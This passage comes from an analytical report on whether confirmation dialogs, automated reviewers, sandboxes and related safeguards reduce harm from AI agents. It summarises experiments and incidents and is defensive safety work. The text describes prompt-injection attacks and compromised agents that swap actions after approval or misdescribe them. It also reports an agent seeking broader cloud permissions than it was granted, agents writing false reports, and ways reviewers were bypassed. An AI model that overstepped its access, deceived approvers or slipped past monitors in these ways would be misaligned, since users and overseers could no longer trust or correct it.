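During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, yet early headlines blamed human error. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the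 safety driver might face charges.

Elish also discusses a 2015 Tesla proposal that closely resembles a confirmation dialog. Before the car changed lanes by itself, the driver would have to "sign off" by clicking the turn signal.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that the treatment had failed. The technicians couldn't have known about the overdoses, and by the time newspapers covered the accidents, investigators had spent months on inquiries and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

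The two best-known accidents with agents differ in a similar way. Summer Yue blamed herself for her lost emails, whereas Replit responded to the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database by changing its product. If Lemkin had clicked "allow" on an obscure command, Replit could have cited his approval.

Elish's argument needs some adjustment for people who supervise their own agents. The operators at Three Mile Island worked with a control room that other people had designed and their employer had chosen. A home user chose the agent, set its task and decided what it can reach, so some of the responsibility is fairly theirs. How much depends on what the dialog showed. If it named the wrong airline and the user approved the payment anyway, they made a mistake of their own. But a user who approves `cargo build` and loses a server key to a hidden script is more like the operators at Three Mile Island,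 because nothing in front of them showed the danger.

Elish's argument applies best to workplaces, where an employer may choose the agent, set the deadline and require an employee to approve what the agent does. It concerns public blame, not legal liability, so readers can't use it to predict how a court would treat an approval.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has made a related argument about government. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. In an interview that Hindi (2025) quotes, Green asks why people who are bad at making statistical predictions should be good at evaluating them.

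That question matters less when people supervise their own agents. They don't have to predict how a stranger will behave, and they usually know who an email is for and what they meant to buy. Yan's overreach experiment tested roughly this favourable case, and participants still approved much of the overreach, though they may have welcomed some of it. But Green's objection applies in full when users have to work out what a script will do.

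Green's point about making flawed systems look acceptable applies more easily here. For example, OpenAI claimed that confirmations made Operator much safer, but gave no evidence that users caught its mistakes. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. A company could meet the same standard with the randomised test described earlier.

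### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output (quoted in Ou, 2026, *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*). The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

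The article doesn't require a dialog before every action. Ou infers that when an action is irreversible, only human oversight beforehand can satisfy the article. This reading is reasonable, since nobody can override an email that has already been sent, but it isn't explicit in the text.

The Act's mention of automation bias implies that having a person present isn't enough. But awareness of the bias may not help much, since developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful than the rest.

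Article 14 of the European Commission's *AI Act* won't affect most agents, because it applies only to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count, but one that edits its owner's code or books a holiday usually wouldn't.

The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty of human oversight is unchanged.

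The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Companies still have no official standard for checking whether a dialog amounts to effective oversight.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used technical standard for connecting AI models to tools, has a stricter written rule. Ou quotes the November 2025 version: "Hosts MUST obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." (A host is the program that the agent runs in.) But the same document states that the protocol can't enforce this rule. Ou found that, as of February 2026, MCP had no standard way to request approval. Developers can label a tool as destructive, but under the specification hosts should not base security decisions on such labels, because a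 malicious developer could label a dangerous tool as safe.

The quoted sentence also leaves open whether one click on "always allow" counts as consent to a thousand later calls. Companies have decided this themselves. Cline, a programming agent, has a "YOLO mode" that approves actions automatically. Ou reports that some users of Anthropic's desktop app altered its code to remove the dialogs.

Read strictly, the MCP sentence calls for a dialog before every action. Like European cookie law, it requires asking the user but doesn't require that asking achieve anything. Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, but it doesn't define how to measure effectiveness.

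### The right to decide

Even a dialog that prevents little harm may be worth having because people are entitled to decide what happens in their name. Surgeons ask for consent although most patients agree, and the practice is justified even if it prevents few bad operations. Similarly, an agent sends email under the user's name and spends the user's money. Schneier treats security as a trade-off and thinks people should judge for themselves whether a burglar alarm is worth the expense.

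This defence covers fewer dialogs than it might seem to. Consent has little value if the person can't understand the question, and most people can't read shell code. It also has little value if the agent can do the same thing another way after a refusal. The right to decide also includes the right to delegate, so a user who lets an agent work alone in a sandbox has exercised that right as much as one who answers 40 dialogs.

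Users also cannot consent on behalf of other people, such as customers whose records an agent might leak. Users' right to decide is therefore a good reason to ask them whom to write to, what to buy and what to publish, but a poor reason to ask them to approve technical commands on systems that other people depend on.

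## Which confirmation dialogs do reduce harm?

Some confirmation dialogs do much better than a line of command text with two buttons. In experiments, people refused more of the harmful requests when the dialog showed more of what the agent had done, or when they had to type something before approving. Other designs change when the agent asks, or limit each approval to what the user saw. There is less evidence that these reduce harm, because the tests either measured something else or involved no people.

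### Showing the combined effect

The most direct comparison of dialogs for agents comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the November 2026 study with the invoice example. Each of its 80 volunteers answered 12 requests from an agent that handled email, shared documents or purchases. Six requests were harmless, and six broke a restriction that the user had set at the start. The researchers tested four dialogs, each with 20 people:

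- a short description of the action
- the description plus exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- the details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps in order
- the same facts as the log, arranged around what the action would bring about

The fourth dialog shows the user's restriction word for word and the exact action that will run. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the log entries behind this statement. The dialog leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

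| Dialog | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement, 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points, came from giving people more information. The gain from arranging the same facts around their effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either dialog. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

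People approved fewer harmless requests too, so part of the drop reflects a greater readiness to refuse anything. But they also got better at telling the two apart. In terms of the sensitivity measure used earlier for rare threats:

short description: z(0.450) − z(0.083) = 1.26

combined effect: z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 1.77

These refusal rates would probably be lower in everyday use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose everyday users refused only 3% of harmless requests, which is about how often Claude Code users refuse anything. If their sensitivity stayed the same, they would refuse 27% of harmful requests with the short description and 46% with the combined effect. The better dialog would help, but users would still approve more than half of the harmful requests.

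The better dialog also takes twice as long to answer. If one dialog in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action, users spend about 12 hours reading for each dangerous action they stop, compared with the 10 hours calculated earlier for the short description. This is a reason to use the better dialog only for actions that are much riskier than average.

These results depend on the dialog stating the effect correctly, as it did in the experiment. In a real product, a monitor would have to determine the effect. In a separate test without people, the study's monitor detected 107 of 120 staged violations. If users approved every request where the monitor missed the problem, the share of harmful requests they refused would fall from 76% to about 68%. A confident but wrong statement could also mislead users who would otherwise have been suspicious, which the researchers have not yet tested. Their participants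 were unpaid and came from social media, and with 20 people per dialog, all the differences are imprecise.

Research on older warnings also supports stating the specific effect. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers, reports that people ignored warnings that a web page "might harm your computer" but paid attention when told the page would try to steal their bank details.

### Making people work before they approve

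Some websites make users type a project's name to delete it. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game's website, secretly run by the researchers, showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software from Microsoft. Some participants saw "Miicr0s0ft" as the publisher instead. Some got an ordinary dialog, while others had to retype the publisher's name before installing the software. In a second experiment, the game asked for permission either to store a cookie or to access every file on the computer.

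| Request | Refused, ordinary dialog | Refused, typing required |
|---|---|---|
| Install from the fake publisher | 39% | 68% |
| Install from Microsoft | 37% | 40% |
| Access to all files | 49% | 93% |
| Permission to store a cookie | 43% | 77% |

With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake publisher hardly more often than the real one. Requiring them to type made them much more likely to refuse the fake publisher and barely changed how often they refused the real one. In the second experiment, the typing requirement also discouraged many people from granting a harmless permission, so much of the extra refusal probably came from the nuisance of typing. Only about 30 people typed in each version of that experiment.

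Reading the name didn't guarantee a good decision either. Of the 31 people who had to type the fake name and still installed the software, 23 correctly picked that name from a list afterwards, so they had noticed it.

Dialogs that require typing also seem to resist habituation. In a third experiment, participants dismissed the same dialog repeatedly for two and a half minutes, until one line changed to tell them to press a different button. With the ordinary dialog, 14% followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 73% of those who had to retype the line. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues then varied the number of repetitions. More repetition cut the share who responded to the change by about two thirds with the ordinary dialog, but made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text.

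Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, considered this task too artificial because careless clicking had no consequences for participants. In their version, 1,236 participants earned a small bonus for each dialog they handled correctly and lost all of it for a careless click. The money made people more careful, and so did a design that required them to move the mouse across the important text. A first loss also made them a little more careful, at least for a short time. But answering dialogs was still the participants' whole job, whereas for an agent's user it interrupts other work.

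Hospitals provide evidence from real work, where errors are rare. A doctor who treats several patients at once can order a drug for the wrong one. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) detected such errors by looking for orders that a clinician placed, quickly withdrew and then placed for another patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the randomised trial that used this measure. One group had to click once to confirm the patient's identity, another had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age, and a third saw no dialog.

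*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that a re-entry dialog reduced errors by 35% in one emergency department, and cites a 41% reduction in the trial. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session in the trial. If one session in 1,000 would otherwise contain such an error, clinicians spend about 4.5 hours (6.6 × 1,000 / 0.41 seconds) for each error they avoid, which is little time when the error could kill someone.

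The measure counts only errors that clinicians noticed soon afterwards, so it misses those that nobody caught. The hospital dialog also had an advantage over many agent dialogs, because the clinician knew which patient they meant. An agent's user is in a similar position when asked to enter the recipient of a payment. Typing a database's name could help someone who has the wrong database open, but not someone who believes the live database is a test copy. A stricter dialog could hide the agent's choice, ask the user to type the intended recipient from memory and compare the two. None of these studies tried that, and none involved an agent.

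People can sometimes notice the wrong target without being interrupted. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined more than 2.5 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because patients with photographs may differ from those without. An agent's maker could try something similar, such as showing a coloured banner whenever the agent is connected to a live database.

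### Choosing when to ask

An agent that asks after every step wastes the user's time, while one that asks only at the end may have done a lot of work based on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) weigh these problems against each other. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

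Their model needs an estimate of how likely each step is to succeed and how long it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo a step. For each possible next checkpoint, it calculates roughly:

expected time = time to check + chance of a mistake × time to find, fix and redo it + expected time for the remaining work

The software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total. Suppose a task has 16 steps of 10 seconds each and the first step goes wrong. A user who checks only at the end waits 160 seconds for the agent to redo the work, while one who checks after four steps waits 40 seconds.

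Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and lengthened them by about 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

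Although 83% of participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, none of these results measure harm, because the agent couldn't do real damage in the simulated tasks. Under this model, users also check work after the agent has done it, which is too late for an email sent to the wrong person.

Under this schedule, the agent asks for confirmation less often as it improves. In a simulation with 16 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, it asks only once, at the end. That makes sense if the agent can redo everything, but a very reliable agent can still delete a database. Zhou and colleagues propose making the schedule account for money and risk and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, but they leave both to future work. For now, their method is a good way to save time on reversible work, but it can't replace a dialog before an irreversible action.

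### Tying the approval to the exact effect

A user can approve a harmless action and the agent can then run a different one. Banks face a similar problem with online payments. European rules require that the code a customer uses to approve a payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that applies this principle to agents:

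1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description of its effect, including every recipient, and stores it.
3. The user's phone shows a card based on that description. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a code calculated from the description.
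5. The gateway runs the stored action once. If the agent has changed any details, nothing runs.

The researchers tested the system with simulated approvers and language models, not with people. In scripted attacks, a compromised agent swapped the action after approval, reused an old approval, applied a standing permission to a new recipient or redirected a file path. All four attacks succeeded every time when the approval wasn't tied to a particular action, and none succeeded against the full system. Of the eight existing agent-building toolkits the researchers could test for this weakness, four let somebody change the action after the user had approved it.

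The trusted card addresses a different problem, an agent that lies about what it is about to do. When the researchers simulated an approver who compares the card with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% if the gateway did. When the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time no matter which of them wrote the card. Removing the explanation from the gateway's card lowered that rate to 5%, which is a good reason to leave it out.

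Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. In one test, a user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, but refused it when shown the gateway's card, which named both recipients. Across all attacks, the models refused 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the figure would have been about 2%.

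People probably wouldn't do as well as the models. The closest test with people is the second dialog in the 80-person study, which showed the exact details of each action. Participants still approved 43% of the harmful requests. Tying the approval to the effect makes sure that a careful decision counts, but it doesn't make users pay attention.

Some simulations also suggest how the system could fail with careless users. Its card offers an "allow similar" option. For an approver who approved 30% of cards without reading them, this option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also permitted later actions. An agent that flooded the user with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against an imperfect approver, even with limits on how often it could ask. These rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often people make mistakes.

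The phone itself made no measurable difference compared with a trusted dialog on the user's computer. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, which is the danger a separate device is meant to address.

### Conditions that favour a dialog

The evidence suggests that a dialog is more likely to reduce harm under five conditions. For each one, the table separates what researchers have measured from inferences about agents in everyday use.

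| Condition | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The dialog shows the consequences | People approved fewer harmful requests from an agent when half of all requests were harmful | The benefit remains when harmful requests are rare |
| The user can judge the action | Clinicians who re-entered a patient's details made fewer wrong-patient errors | Users will catch an agent's wrong recipient or amount in the same way |
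| The dialog is rare | Repetition made people miss changes in an ordinary dialog | Users will read an agent's dialog if they seldom see one |
| The action is irreversible | No test isolated this condition | Refusing prevents a larger loss, which justifies more reading time |
| The approval covers only what the user saw | Software stopped attacks that changed the action after approval | This prevents a meaningful share of real accidents |

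Making dialogs rare helps most if a larger share of the remaining ones concern real dangers, as with the browser warnings that people mostly obeyed. If a company removes nine in ten dialogs at random, users save time, but the next dialog is as likely as before to concern a harmless action. A rare dialog should also look different from common ones, so people don't dismiss it out of habit.

The user has to recognise the danger when the dialog appears. Irreversible actions don't automatically get the user's attention, since Anthropic's testers approved most commands that were clearly dangerous. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, the dialog could show that the database is live, how many customers' records it holds and whether a backup exists. This dialog could meet all five conditions, whereas a request to run an unfamiliar script fails at least the first two.

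### Would the gains last for months?

The tests with agents were short. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes in the 80-person study and about 15 minutes in the scheduling experiment. The emergency department's project is more reassuring because it lasted eight weeks, but it involved a different kind of dialog.

Dialogs that require typing are the most likely to stay effective with repeated use, because the user can't skip the important text. Busse and colleagues note that in the earlier experiments, people didn't get faster at the typing dialog with practice. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that re-entering the patient's details added 6.2 seconds on average, but only 4.0 for staff who knew the system well. These staff may have typed more efficiently or thought less about what they were entering.

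The text people have to type probably matters too. In the repetition experiment, the line kept changing because it included a count of the dialogs so far. Typing "delete" every time might become as automatic as clicking. The statement of the combined effect is even more vulnerable to habit, since a user can learn to press the button without reading it.

Users may also turn off a dialog that takes effort. In the fake-publisher experiment, typing raised the refusal rate from 39% to 68%. If more than about 42% of users switched off the typing dialog but would have kept an ordinary one, the ordinary dialog would stop more harm. This is a realistic risk, since most of Claude Code's command-line users have already turned off some of its dialogs. A company could reduce this risk by requiring typing only for a few irreversible actions. To find out whether the benefit lasts, it could run the randomised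 test described earlier over several months and compare how many harmful requests users refuse in the first and last weeks.

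## What prevents harm without asking the user?

Even a good confirmation dialog helps only if someone reads it, so companies also use safeguards that work when the user isn't paying attention. Automated review uses a second model, instead of the user, to approve or block actions. Sandboxes, fixed rules and narrow credentials prevent the agent from taking some actions, and reversible storage lets the user undo damage to files.

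### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic described how auto mode treats different actions:

- Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do commands that a narrow rule of the user's allows.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
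- A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewing model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into approving an action. It also withholds tool results because they may contain prompt injections. One drawback is that the model can't tell whether an agent cancelling "job abc123" found that name in a list or made it up.

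A blocked agent receives the reason and continues, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it has no way to show the user a dialog, the session ends. These dialogs are rare and follow repeated signs of trouble, so users have more reason to read them than ordinary dialogs.

Anthropic's configuration guide distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. One soft block prevents force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, unless the user asks for exactly that action. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't. A hard block applies whatever the user has asked for. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But a model still decides whether a hard block applies, so it can miss a case.

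*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction came from the user. That makes sense if the user meant the instruction, but auto mode won't protect someone who pastes in instructions without reading them.

Anthropic's tests from March show what the second stage changes:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
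|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. With only 52 cases of overreach, the true miss rate for such cases could be between about 9% and 30%.

Even rare false alarms add up. In a session with 40 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block is:

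1 − 0.996⁴⁰ ≈ 15%

This assumes that the errors are independent. If they are, false alarms alone could explain how often auto mode blocked something at Gusto. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry.

### Tests that Anthropic arranged

In August 2026 Anthropic reported two tests by outside companies. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more information, such as whether a project's code was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

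Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low, because Anthropic had studied some of the attacks. Anthropic also notes that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, on several models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

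| | Without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zeros are good news for users of Claude Code but are weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the attacks almost never worked without it. Automated review had a much clearer effect in Codex, where it prevented 69% of the attacks that succeeded without it. The attacks' designers had tuned them against an older Anthropic model, so none were tuned to the models in the test. Each scenario ran ten times, so the 720 attempts are less informative than 720 different attacks would be. Attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

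Anthropic commissioned this work and chose which results to publish. Apollo's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), contains no figures but raises questions that the tests left open, including what it means for a user to authorise an action in a task that runs for days. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and also objected to the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's own experiment. Later that month, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running agents in a sandbox without access to important credentials.

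### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, using the spring version. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the request leaves open which resources the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions.

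Auto mode missed dangerous actions partly because the reviewing model doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same result. On clean-up tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 93% of the dangerous actions.

The reviewing model also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so its sensitivity, in the sense used earlier for human reviewers, was close to zero.

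Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Another person might do no better than the model on these tasks, because the request doesn't contain the answer. But the user who wrote the request often knows the answer, so ambiguity is one of the better reasons to ask.

### Judging a command by its effects

Like a dialog that shows only a command, automated review can also fail because the command's text may not reveal its effect. For example, `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

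In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to block it. Caper saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there without internet access, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and whether it tried to contact another computer. A model reads a summary of these effects. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

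The test used 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Safeguard | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewing model, without the summary of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |

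A suspicious reviewer model could tell harmful commands from their safe twins when it saw a summary of what had happened. Without the summary, it could prevent most of the harm only by blocking most of the safe commands too. Asking it to predict the effects didn't solve this, because it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

The test hid the danger where auto mode is weakest. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 10.0% under Caper in Claude Code. Auto mode ran with models from other companies, so these results don't show how well it works with Anthropic's. The comparison is still informative because both systems used the same models in the same software.

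Caper's median decision took 3.2 seconds, about a fifth of the time people needed to answer a conventional dialog in the 80-person study. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can't unsend an email, for example, so a real product would have to hold such actions until the review is over. A malicious tool could also behave well during the trial run and cause harm later, which the researchers didn't test.

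### Limits that don't depend on a model's judgement

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, rejects AI-based protection against prompt injection because a model may judge the same thing differently from one time to the next. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a reviewing model misses each attack with a probability of 7%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is:

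1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

A sandbox that can't reach the attacker's server would stop all 20 attempts to send data there.

Sandboxes can also replace most dialogs. By default, Codex's sandbox lets it read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but automated review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

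Cutting 720 dialogs to three interrupts users far less, but it isn't evidence that the reviewing model prevented harm. The model rejected 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved, and at that rate it would reject six or seven out of 720. The seven denials could therefore all be actions that users would have allowed, though some of those may have been dangerous.

OpenAI measured safety separately, on artificial cases. The reviewing model denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when deletions and tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses minor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the feature does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it. The feature also does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

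A sandbox doesn't protect the things inside it from the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studied 290 reports and found that a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, which pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Others allowed the agent to delete project files or leak a password it could access.

Fixed prohibitions suit actions that an agent should never take. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. However, rules about commands have the same weakness as the command filters described earlier. Anthropic's guide warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` doesn't cover a command with an option between `git` and `push`. A rule about a folder or a network address is harder to evade if it covers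 every program the agent can run.

With narrow credentials, the service an agent connects to enforces limits on what the agent can do. An agent whose database account can only read data can't delete a row, whatever command it sends. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but automated review blocked it. If the agent's own account had been unable to assign that role, the attempt would have failed without any review. Narrow credentials take more setup, because somebody has to work out what each task needs and create an account that allows only that.

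### Does human approval add anything to strict rules?

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared rules, warnings to the model and human approval as defences against prompt injection. Their strictest rules allowed only the actions, destinations and data flows that the current task needed. They tested these rules on 13 tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B:

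| Share of attacks that succeeded | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 86% |
| A list of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Rules specific to the task | 1% | 8% |

The models still tried to carry out most of the attacks under the strictest rules, but the software blocked them. The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without these rules. The few attacks that succeeded all involved the same task, in which the agent wrote a false report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the rules couldn't check whether it was true.

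The researchers then simulated a human reviewer to see what one would add. They assumed the reviewer would catch 90% of harmful requests at first, and fewer as requests piled up. Asking this reviewer about severe actions did not change any measure of attacks, because the strict rules had already blocked all the harmful ones.

Approval helped only with suspicious actions that the rules permitted. When the reviewer also checked minor actions after the agent had read untrusted content, the success rate of a fully compromised agent fell from 23.1% to 8.7%. This added about 0.6 dialogs per harmless task. The drop might be much smaller with real users. If they refused only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the success rate would fall to about 20% at best.

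Without any rules, the rate of severe harm from a compromised agent that kept asking was 100%, because the simulated reviewer eventually approved a request. Refusing everything after the first request in a task reduced the rate to 17%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed reviewer, but the main finding doesn't. A dialog can't improve on a rule that already blocks the action, so it's more useful for actions that the rules have to allow but whose content may be wrong.

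### Undoing changes to files

Some damage is tolerable if the user can reverse it. Among the 290 reports, 40% of those with a known outcome involved permanent loss. The researchers behind that study built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files:

1. The agent works as usual, but YoloFS stores every change in a staging area.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
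3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them.

YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. The user can save the answer as a rule for that file or folder, and the rule then applies to every command.

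In 11 tasks where a routine command secretly damaged files, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. Without YoloFS, it failed in ten. In the three tasks where Claude Code with YoloFS didn't reverse the damage, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, it saw that a command for publishing a project had deleted the source code and considered this normal. The real files were still intact, but they would have stayed that way only if a user had spotted the problem in the final review. No users took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have spotted it.

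The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to notice. Wu, Chen and colleagues later tried YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks. The agent undid changes in 66 of them, and 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. That is about half the rate without any safeguard, but five times the rate with Caper in Claude Code. An agent that has just run a command may accept the result too readily, whereas Caper leaves the decision to a separate model.

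On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed the user 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were almost the same (99% and 98%). But the final review is a kind of confirmation dialog. Although it shows real changes instead of a command, a user can still approve them out of habit.

### How the options compare

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Cost | What users see |
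|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review | Many clearly dangerous actions | Ambiguous requests, effects hidden in scripts | Extra use of a model, some false alarms | Little, until it blocks something |
| Review after a trial run | Hidden damage to files | Delayed damage, actions that can't wait | A few seconds per command | Little, until it blocks something |
| Sandbox | Access to anything outside it | Damage inside it | Setup, blocked legitimate work | Failed commands or requests to leave it |
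| Fixed prohibitions | Actions that match a rule | The same action in other words | Writing and updating rules | Nothing, until a rule applies |
| Narrow credentials | Whatever the account can't do | Misuse of what it can do | An account for each kind of task | Failed requests |
| Reversible file changes | Permanent loss of files | Leaked secrets, sent messages | A review at the end | A list of changes |

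These safeguards work best together because each fails in different cases. A sandbox can limit the damage from a hidden script that automated review lets through, and undo can restore project files that the sandbox leaves exposed. The best protection against data leaks is to keep secrets and network access away from the agent.

### Trusting safeguards that stay out of sight

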